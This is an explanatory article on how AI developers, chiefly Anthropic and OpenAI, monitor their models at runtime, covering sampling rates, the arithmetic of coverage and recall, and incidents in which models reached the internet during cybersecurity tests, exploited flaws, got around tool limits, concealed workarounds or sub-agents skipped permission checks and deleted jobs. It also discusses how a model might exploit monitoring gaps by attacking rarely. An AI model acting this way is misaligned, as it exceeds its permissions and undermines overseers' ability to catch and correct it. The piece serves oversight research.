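# Runtime monitoring by AI developers: what it reveals about misbehaving models and what it misses

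## What runtime monitoring is and who can do it

Runtime monitoring is the practice of recording and inspecting what an AI model does while it is in use. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps some of its models' text inputs and outputs, along with records of their actions, and uses software to search them for unwanted behavior. People then read part of what the software flags. The practice matters most for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because an agent can delete a file or submit a form before anyone has read what it wrote.

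*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything about how they review their own agents' sessions after the event. Outsiders therefore know this work mainly through those two companies' own accounts.

### What one session leaves behind

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing and fix it. The first record is the prompt, which includes the engineer's request, the product's standing instructions and any attached files. The model then writes a chain of thought, which is its reasoning before it acts or answers. OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety document released with the model) that training teaches the model to refine this reasoning, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.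 An odd plan may therefore appear in the chain of thought before the model acts on it.

The model then makes a tool call, which is a single action taken through software, such as a command that lists the backup folder. Because the model only produces text, a separate program called a scaffold runs the command and puts the output, called the tool result, into the model's next input. This cycle of reasoning, call and result may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its reply to the engineer. These pieces, stored in order, make up the transcript of the session.

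Other records lie outside the transcript. As the model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. These are lost unless someone saves them or reads them immediately with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. The machine that runs the tool calls also logs programs started, files changed, and network addresses contacted. These logs don't depend on the agent's account of itself, so an investigator will believe them over the agent's reply if the reply reports a corrected setting but the server log shows a deleted folder. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's security team already monitors servers and staff computers with tools meant to detect outside attackers and malicious insiders, and these tools may also catch a misbehaving model.

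Websites also keep a trace of the agents that visit them. According to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, Anthropic documents the labels that its software attaches to web requests, such as "Claude-User", but publishes no fixed list of network addresses. A website's owner can therefore search for the label but can't check it against an official address range.

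What a monitor can conclude depends on which of these pieces it receives. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one monitor that reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and another that also reads the prompt. The first can detect alarming reasoning, but it has more trouble distinguishing an unauthorized deletion from one the user requested. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do only weak reasoning outside the visible text, too weak to repeatedly work out a complex sabotage plan without leaving signs. Developers have to reassess this for each new model.

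### Who holds the records

Whoever operates the machine that runs a model can see the text and, in principle, the model's activations. The model's tool calls are carried out on another machine, often owned by a different organisation, and that machine's operator can see what actually happened.

| Where the model is in use | Transcript | Activations | System and network logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's company | Developer | Developer | Developer |
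| The developer's own product | Developer and user | Developer | Developer for tools it hosts; user for tools on the user's computer |
| The developer's API (the interface for customers' software) | Customer; developer while it retains the data | Developer | Customer |
| Another company's cloud | Customer and cloud company; developer as contracts allow | Whoever operates the servers | Customer and cloud company |
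| An outside evaluator | Evaluator; developer too if it serves the model | Whoever serves the model | Evaluator |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

The developer holds everything only in the first row, which helps explain why most published findings concern agents working inside AI companies. The second row is mixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own computer, so the text reaches Anthropic's servers but the effects stay on that computer. Since 11 August 2026, business customers have also been able to collect the text through an Anthropic interface that returns full transcripts of these local sessions, according to the software vendor Hyrax in *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Hyrax objects that the logs cannot show whether anyone had properly granted the agent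 the access it used. That is a fair description of a transcript's limits, though Hyrax has products to sell.

With the API, the customer writes the scaffold and owns the machines it runs on. The developer still receives any tool results the scaffold sends back to the model, but for some customers it has agreed to zero data retention, which means it does not keep those results or any other prompts and outputs. Sales through a cloud company add another party. Anthropic offers its main models both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also makes versions called Claude Gov for national-security users, who must hold clearances and work on accredited networks. In February Anthropic said that it did not monitor those users' use of Claude Gov.

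Outside evaluators, who test models for the developer or for a government, became a difficult case for monitoring in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in a third party's environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic had transcripts to search, but the setting that made the runs dangerous was in the third party's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has since asked such partners to monitor a model's thinking, actions and network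 activity continuously, using a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise.

When someone downloads a model's weights and runs the model at home or in a company's data centre, the developer receives no data from it, so only the person or company running the model can monitor it. The developer learns of misbehaviour only if someone reports it.

A developer can also hold records of a model's activity without inspecting them. In February, Anthropic served many outside customers from its own systems, but it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage by the model in outside customers' sessions, beyond what users and researchers chose to report.

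### Misbehaviour, misuse and the moment of inspection

A model misbehaves when it takes an action that it was not asked to take and that its developer or user did not want. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm and the model does as asked, for example by helping with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of misbehaviour in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

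Some cases involve both misuse by a person and misbehaviour by the model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) counts assisting fraud, along with sabotaging code, among the failures of models acting as agents. If a person wanted the fraud, that person also misused the model. A model can also misbehave without bad intent. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident, which Anthropic called a clear violation of what the user intended.

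This makes misbehaviour narrower and more visible than misalignment, AI researchers' term for a model having the wrong aims or dispositions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August definition, under which misalignment is a property of a computation inside the model and counts even when the output looks harmless. Monitors that read transcripts work from what a model wrote and did, so any conclusion about its aims is an inference.

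The same tools can detect misuse by users and misbehaviour by models, but they have to look for different things. A request for weapon instructions is often enough to indicate misuse. Whether an agent misbehaved by deleting a folder depends on what the user asked for, so the monitor at an evaluator needs information about the scope of the exercise. Anthropic made this distinction in February. Its automatic screens for bioweapons and other misuse ran on much of its internal traffic, but it did not count them as aimed at sabotage by a model.

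Monitors also differ in timing. A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs and can stop it. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one for its test environments. When a model tries to break out of the environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterward and can only raise an alert, or flag. It can use the outcome of a whole sequence of actions and does not interrupt work, but by then the first harmful action has already happened. Anthropic defends offline monitoring for actions that people can reverse, or whose damage is small compared with the value of catching a misaligned model early, but this argument does not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server.

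### Coverage, recall and base rates

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. Coverage is the share of activity that it inspects. Recall is the share of bad cases in the inspected activity that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is how often misbehaviour occurs in all activity, which depends on the model and its work, not on the choice of monitor.

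If 10 of 10,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, the base rate is 0.1%. A monitor that inspects a random half of the sessions will, on average, inspect 5 of the bad ones. With a recall of 80%, it flags 4 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 50 of the 4,995 harmless sessions it inspects. A reviewer then has about 54 flagged sessions, of which 4 contain misbehaviour, and the other 6 bad sessions are not flagged. If the monitor picks sessions at random, the share of all misbehaviour it flags is coverage times recall, here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

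These invented numbers are plausible, since one of the monitors in the April update flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it inspected. When misbehavior is rare, even a good monitor flags more harmless cases than real ones. A low base rate also affects people who act as monitors. Claude Code usually asks its user to approve unfamiliar commands, which makes the user a kind of blocking monitor. Anthropic found this check weak, probably because almost every command is harmless and users grow less careful.

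Coverage can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic introduced classifiers to block bioweapons misuse in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the next eleven months the classifiers did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations. They could not catch any misuse in those conversations, however high their recall was elsewhere.

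### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test models before release on tasks they choose themselves, while runtime monitoring covers the tasks that users bring. One reason to do both is that testing can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. For 10,000 test sessions, that is a little under 10%, so a developer who sees nothing has learned little. A million sessions of real use will contain about ten instances.

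The calculation overstates how well testing works, because it assumes that the tests reproduce the conditions that trigger the behaviour. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code only under conditions that an audit was unlikely to create. The pre-release audit did not catch the model, but monitoring detected its harmful behaviour. The exercise involved only one model, which had not been trained to disguise the behaviour. Audits had caught misaligned models in all of the company's earlier exercises of this kind.

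Models may also recognise a test, which could distort the results. In a set of extreme scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, often wrote that it suspected a test, according to the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic assumed that the model had the same suspicion in other runs without writing it down, and declined to report full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. When researchers suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations linked to recognising a test, some bad behaviour increased modestly, chiefly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

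In Anthropic's view, records of real use avoid this problem because there is no test to recognise. But they are less varied than tests, since ordinary work seldom contains the strange or hostile situations that a tester would invent. The July incidents also complicate Anthropic's claim, because a model can evidently act in the real world as though it were in a test. In those incidents, the models' instructions had described the environments as simulated, and according to Anthropic's preliminary analysis, the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

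A model with hidden aims might behave well for months because it has decided that it cannot risk being caught. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle but considers it very unlikely for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which it believes would have slipped up at some point. If that is right, a clean record is decent evidence about such models. It is weaker evidence about a model that is better at concealment, and a developer cannot tell from monitoring alone which kind of model it has.

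### From misuse to the conduct of agents

Monitoring of agents' own conduct developed alongside defences against misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) said that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, had so far taken effect mainly against high-stakes misuse by people. The report itself dealt with harm from a model's autonomous actions. By February 2026 Anthropic was sampling the Claude Code sessions of most of its staff, and by April its monitors covered the majority of its internal agent use. OpenAI's March system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has a section on misalignment and internal deployment as well as measures against misuse for cyberattacks. After the July incidents Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most of the remaining internal use of its frontier agents and conceded that its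 earlier monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Thezvi concluded, more harshly, that a company that finds such incidents only in a retrospective review, and only because of events at OpenAI, should be less sure that it would notice the next one.

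## Deciding which activity to record

A developer that wants to notice misbehaviour has to decide in advance which activity to record and how much of that record a monitor will read. What is recorded and what is read can differ a good deal. In April 2026 Anthropic kept every transcript from reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score) and most transcripts from evaluations, but its offline monitoring of agents did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Separate monitors covered the training runs, and Anthropic admitted that these might not reliably catch rare, serious incidents.

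A stored transcript that nobody reads raises no alert, but investigators can return to it later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by September the company had searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. When an agent works without a transcript, investigators have only the traces on other machines. Those may show what the agent did, but not what its user asked for or what the agent wrote while it was deciding.

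### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has published the more detailed figures on coverage. It samples its internal traffic in exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and the completion that answers it. A completion is everything the model writes in that step, whether reasoning, a tool call or a reply. Both of Anthropic's monitors are Claude models, one reading only completions and the other also reading prompts. The rates below come from Anthropic's April update, and the August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi quotes, gives the same percentages.

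| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | Completion | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Exchanges with tool calls that act on something, from the most common agent software | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
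| Additional sample of all traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02% |
| Anything that the completion monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The table applies to most of Anthropic's staff. The rates generally fall as the activity becomes less likely to change anything outside the conversation. An agent that reasons and then acts in widely used software is monitored most closely, while an employee's ordinary question to a model may have a one-in-5,000 chance of reaching a monitor.

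A monitor that samples 25% of exchanges can read more than a quarter of the activity, because an agent's prompt normally includes the session so far. If it samples the fortieth exchange, it can also read the thirty-nine before it. In a session with ten eligible exchanges, the probability that it samples at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Anthropic said in April that the monitor therefore covered the majority of prompts from its most common agent software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, puts the share for August at roughly half of the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Prompts and tokens are different units, so the two figures don't show that coverage fell.

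The August report qualified these rates. The 25% rate applied to tool calls that might have a significant effect, and to coding software in particular. Anthropic did not apply the 0.02% sample consistently, and it left some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, though it logged most of that traffic. At the end of August, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use but gave no new sampling rates. The table may therefore understate present coverage, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

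Outsiders have had little chance to check any of these numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Another member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the monitoring pipeline earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but that exercise tested whether the monitors could be beaten and did not audit how much traffic reaches them.

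### OpenAI's 99.9%

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. It said the rest, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups, and that it was working to cover this traffic too. The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought and tool calls.

OpenAI's figure is far higher than most of Anthropic's rates, but it is a share of coding traffic, while Anthropic's lower rates apply to a mixture of everything else its staff do with models. For the most common agent software, Anthropic also has a monitor that inspects every completion with extended thinking, though without the prompt. A high figure for coding is also little guide to other activity, such as evaluations. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability during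 an evaluation, and Anthropic credits that event with prompting its own search in July.

The missing 0.1% also deserves more suspicion than its size suggests. If a company's agents make ten million exchanges, up to 10,000 go unread. These come mainly from set-ups that somebody built by hand or runs locally, which may also lack the permission checks and other protections of the standard software. Skipping them is therefore riskier than skipping a random 10,000, which would resemble the exchanges the monitor does read.

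The comparison can cover only these two companies because the Centre for the Governance of AI knew of no others that had published anything of the kind.

### What a small sample can catch

At Anthropic's 0.2% sampling rate, if the monitor draws exchanges independently, the chance that it reads at least one of *k* exchanges is 1 − 0.998ᵏ. This is 18% for 100 exchanges and 86% for 1,000. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity-evaluation incidents all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at that rate.

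The exchange that the monitor reads may still be harmless. Suppose an agent works through 1,000 exchanges and deletes the wrong folder in one of them. The monitor has an 86% chance of drawing at least one of the exchanges, but only a 0.2% chance of drawing the one with the deletion. Nearly all the others are routine, such as a file listing or the output of a test.

A recorded exchange that comes after the deletion can still reveal it, because the prompt includes the session's history. If the deletion happens at exchange 500, it appears in 501 exchanges, and the probability of recording at least one of them is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰¹, or about 63%. If the deletion is the agent's last action, the probability falls to 0.2%. Long sessions also exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The agent software then replaces the early exchanges with a summary, which may omit the deletion. Even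 if the monitor receives evidence of the deletion, it may not recognise it.

A thin sample works much better for estimating how common a frequent fault is. A 0.2% sample of a million exchanges contains 2,000, and a fault that occurs in 1% of exchanges will turn up about twenty times among them, which is enough for a rough estimate. Rare faults require far more traffic. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had been dishonest about working around an obstacle, or had tried to make such an action harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. Even at that upper limit of one completion in 500,000, a developer sampling at 0.2% would need 250 million exchanges to expect a single case in its sample.

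Anthropic replies that a model bent on sabotage would probably try more than once. A footnote to the April update supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. This maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows. So with three or more opportunities, even a model that chose *p* to maximise its chance of attacking exactly once would more often attack either never or at least twice.

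The calculation is not enough to support the argument, because "never or at least twice" includes the cases in which the model never attacks. When *n* is large, such a model makes no attacks about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. So if it attacks at all, it is more likely than not to attack only once. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to tune *p* so well, but this is reassuring only if the model errs by attacking too often rather than too rarely.

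Repetition also raises the chance of sampling a harmful exchange far more when the sampling rate is high. If there are two harmful exchanges, a monitor has a 44% chance of sampling at least one at the 25% rate and a 0.4% chance at the 0.2% rate. The argument from repetition is fair for Anthropic's main coding agents but close to worthless for the thinly sampled traffic.

These calculations also assume that the gaps fall at random. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what its monitors miss, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It argues that the gaps still behave like a fixed loss of recall, because Mythos Preview did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. Anthropic left the details out of the public version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This is security by obscurity,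 as Anthropic acknowledges, and it works only until a model guesses or discovers the omitted details.

Thezvi would rather give every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of inspection, so that no class of activity is certain to go unread. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic would nearly do this if the company applied it consistently. But the sample is so small that an agent would need 10,000 exchanges, rather than 1,000, to reach an 86% chance that a monitor reads at least one of them.

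### The sub-agents that deleted jobs

Anthropic's August report describes a failure that occurred where no monitor was present, and ai.rud.is gives a fuller account. The company neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the task involved starting further agents. Old instructions led the main agent to start these sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, the requests for approval that normally precede risky commands. The sub-agents also ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of the cluster's computing jobs.

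Anthropic discovered the agent because of the deletion and shut it down. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this and can only infer the agent's intention from the damage. The benign explanation is plausible. Mythos Preview had twice before deleted large numbers of jobs, and in those cases Anthropic's monitor flagged the exchanges. A later filtering stage failed to pass them on to a human reviewer, probably because it concentrated on the most serious kinds of risk, but Anthropic still had records it could use to check whether those deletions were inadvertent.

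Relying on damage to reveal misbehavior also misses any harm that nobody happens to notice. Missing jobs are easy to spot, but if the sub-agent had copied a file it should not have read, or weakened a security setting, the cluster would have carried on as before and the employee might never have found out.

The set-up is as troubling as the deletion. One of the dangers Anthropic assessed in April was a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model arranges for copies of itself to run inside the company without oversight. Here, an employee's exemption from logging and a set of outdated instructions were enough to leave agents working among very sensitive resources with no permission checks or monitoring, without any scheming by a model. An investigator who found an apparent rogue deployment would therefore need records to rule out carelessness before suspecting the model.

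Anthropic has since introduced blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. As of the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without a flag

The other large failure concerned misuse by people, but it came from faulty record-keeping that could as easily have hidden misbehaviour by a model. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose contractors converse with models or rate their answers, and it uses this feedback in its work on the models. The Next Web reports that the bioweapons classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on any traffic through these human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, mostly in open-ended conversations.

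The cause was a single setting that Anthropic meant for internal use only. On these platforms, it turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of their flags. If it had turned off only the blocking, dangerous requests would have gone through, but a reviewer could have found the flags in the logs. With logging off too, there were no flags to find, which is also what a reviewer would see if nobody had made a dangerous request.

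Someone might have realized from the empty log that the classifier wasn't monitoring the traffic. Part of that traffic came from red-teaming, in which people were paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model, and a working classifier would surely have flagged some of it.

The transcripts themselves survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both good and bad potential uses.

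This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the conversations Sonnet 5 passed over would have strengthened the evidence, but The Next Web's account mentions no such sample.

Another reason Anthropic thinks the gap did little harm is that most of the conversations were short, and it believes meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Thezvi objects that someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer, which a short conversation can supply. The objection seems right, but it concerns how bad a missed case might be and gives no reason to think the review missed one.

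Because of the gap, Anthropic has also raised its February 2026 risk rating for known kinds of biological and chemical weapons from very low to low. The February risk report had not considered the human-feedback platforms, and the setting was still switched on at the time. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

A separate lapse on the same platforms supports the same conclusion. Contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic responded well once it knew, containing the problem within 90 minutes, but it found out only through an outside tip in April.

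Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Why coverage stays partial

One reason to inspect only part of the traffic is cost, which is highest for a monitor that reads prompts. Each prompt repeats the session so far, so the total text to read grows with the square of the session's length. If every exchange adds one unit of text, a monitor that reads every full prompt processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units over *n* exchanges, while one that reads only completions processes at most *n*. Over 200 exchanges, that is 20,100 units against at most 200. The real difference in cost is smaller because the developer can reuse some computation between exchanges. It still helps explain why Anthropic can inspect every completion from its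 main agents but only a quarter of their prompts.

OpenAI's figure suggests that cost is not the deciding factor. The company runs its most powerful models over nearly all of its coding traffic, and another developer could do the same if it chose to pay. A developer can also save money by having the monitor read each transcript once, after the session ends, but it would then discover misbehaviour later, and the monitor would have to find one bad action in a very long text. Human reviewers are scarcer than computing power. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 flagged sessions a week by hand, so wider coverage would help only if the filters that run before human review could handle the extra flags.

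Local and bespoke set-ups are harder to record reliably. A developer can build recording into its standard agent software, but an employee who writes their own script may leave it out. Recording on the servers that run the model is more robust, because every request passes through them, whatever software sent it. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls at that level to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than usual.

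Restricted data is a stronger reason not to record an agent's activity. To judge what an agent did with a confidential file, a monitor generally has to see some of the file's contents, and the stored transcript becomes a second copy that the company must protect. This problem is most serious with customers' data, but it also applies to the company's own. The case against recording is therefore strongest for the most sensitive work, where a misbehaving agent could also do the most damage. A company can record this work but limit who may read the records and how long it keeps them. Those limits are less of a burden than having no records when it needs to investigate.

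Surfaces that nobody has listed are the worst of these problems, because they don't appear in any figure. A developer can calculate coverage only from the activity it knows about. Suppose it inspects half of 100 million known exchanges, and its models take part in another 25 million that it hasn't counted. It will report coverage of 50% when the true figure is 40%. Anthropic's human-feedback platforms were an unlisted surface in its February risk assessment. Its first search for the July incidents had a similar flaw. The search covered only the evaluations in which Anthropic believed its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic later found transcripts outside that set, one of which contained a fourth incident.

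To help with failures of this kind, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, recommends keeping the log running even if blocking stops, and regularly sending known bad inputs through the system to check that they trigger an alarm. On the human-feedback platforms, a single planted request for weapons advice could have exposed the fault on the first day. The post also proposes automatically comparing the requests that enter a system with the records that come out. This may be the most useful suggestion for a developer that runs its own models, since the servers' count of requests does not depend on anyone's list of surfaces. If the servers handled a million requests and the monitoring system can account for only 900,000, the developer has to explain the missing 100,000.

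Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes a more ambitious target, an "eyes on everything" state in which the company would keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for threats and worrying behaviour. Thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to it. Even in that state, somebody would have to decide which activities are critical, and in February Anthropic would probably not have counted the contractors' chats as critical.

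## Monitoring customers' use within privacy limits

A developer can record the agents its own staff use whenever it chooses, but it has less freedom with customers' conversations. These may contain patients' records, legal advice or unreleased source code, and the developer has promised some customers not to keep any of this material. How well it can monitor customers' use depends on those promises as well as on its detectors.

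### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep, and who can read it

Consumers have the least control. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and outputs from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions, for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, Anthropic deletes conversations within 30 days of the user deleting them, but may use a conversation that its safety systems have flagged even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its consumer plans either, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

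By default, OpenAI logs all API use to look for abuse and keeps the logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Business customers can negotiate for zero data retention, and if OpenAI approves, it leaves their content out of the logs. Some features are ineligible, such as OpenAI's interface for agents, which stores an agent's working data until the customer deletes it. A company that wants nothing kept has to run its agents some other way.

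Anthropic also offers zero data retention, but on 9 June 2026 it stopped offering it for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these now include three generations of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Each Fable model shares its underlying model with a Mythos model but has stronger safeguards and is more widely available. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from all Covered Models for at least 30 days by default, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

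Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

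| Arrangement for business customers | Where the text is kept | What the developer's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Conversations opened by approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
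| OpenAI, API by default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Logged prompts and responses |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere, with exceptions for some features | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert, plus the same images |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | In encrypted logs at OpenAI | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
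| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | The flagged content |

OpenAI can impose either of the last two arrangements on a customer that already has zero data retention, by making particular models ineligible for zero data retention. It reserves Safety Retention for when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it promises written notice beforehand. Advance notice is fair to honest customers, but it would also warn anyone who is misusing a model.

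A developer can check all traffic even under zero data retention, because a classifier can inspect each request while the model is processing it and then discard the text. Anthropic's classifiers run on all Covered Model traffic, including traffic the company does not retain. Without stored text, however, a developer cannot compare today's request with last week's, or go back after an incident and search for something it had not known to look for.

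### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic argues for retention on the grounds that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its examples include government espionage, data extortion, and sending hundreds of variants of a blocked request. OpenAI accepts this premise. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that a person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from a system administrator, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

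Weak signs of an attack can become strong evidence when a developer combines them across an account's sessions. As an invented example, suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the attacker's sessions contains a mild sign that is 1.5 times as common among attackers as among other users. One such session raises the odds that the account belongs to an attacker to only 1.5 in 100,000. Thirty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, which raises the probability to roughly two in three. A developer that discards each session before the next arrives only ever has the evidence from one session. A security consultant who asks about break-ins every day would produce the same pattern innocently, so somebody still has to find out what the account is doing.

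Customers may benefit from this too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or API key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Security teams keep logs of ordinary computer systems for the same reason. The blog says the problem is that Anthropic overrode a preference customers had already expressed, and it expects some heavily regulated companies to leave.

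Those customers have good reasons to object. A bank or hospital that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients, change contracts and show regulators how the new holder protects the data. Some rules also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rule would have exposed the questions, so the public did not get that independent measurement of the model.

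Stored text can also reach people whom neither party intended. In 2025, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, a court order in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had no data of theirs to preserve. A promise to restrict access to stored text does not protect it from court orders or theft.

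Published cases of misuse are weak evidence of how much the 30-day rule helps. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, that attackers preferred easier targets, or that Anthropic missed something. The rule had also been in force for less than three months of that period.

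Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Anthropic changed course in September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal after pushback from businesses, less than three months after the rule took effect.

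The 30-day retention rule remains the default for Covered Models. As a temporary measure, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until they can move to a new arrangement. For those customers, Anthropic is going without the records it had called essential, which suggests it considers the risk tolerable for a few months among businesses it has vetted.

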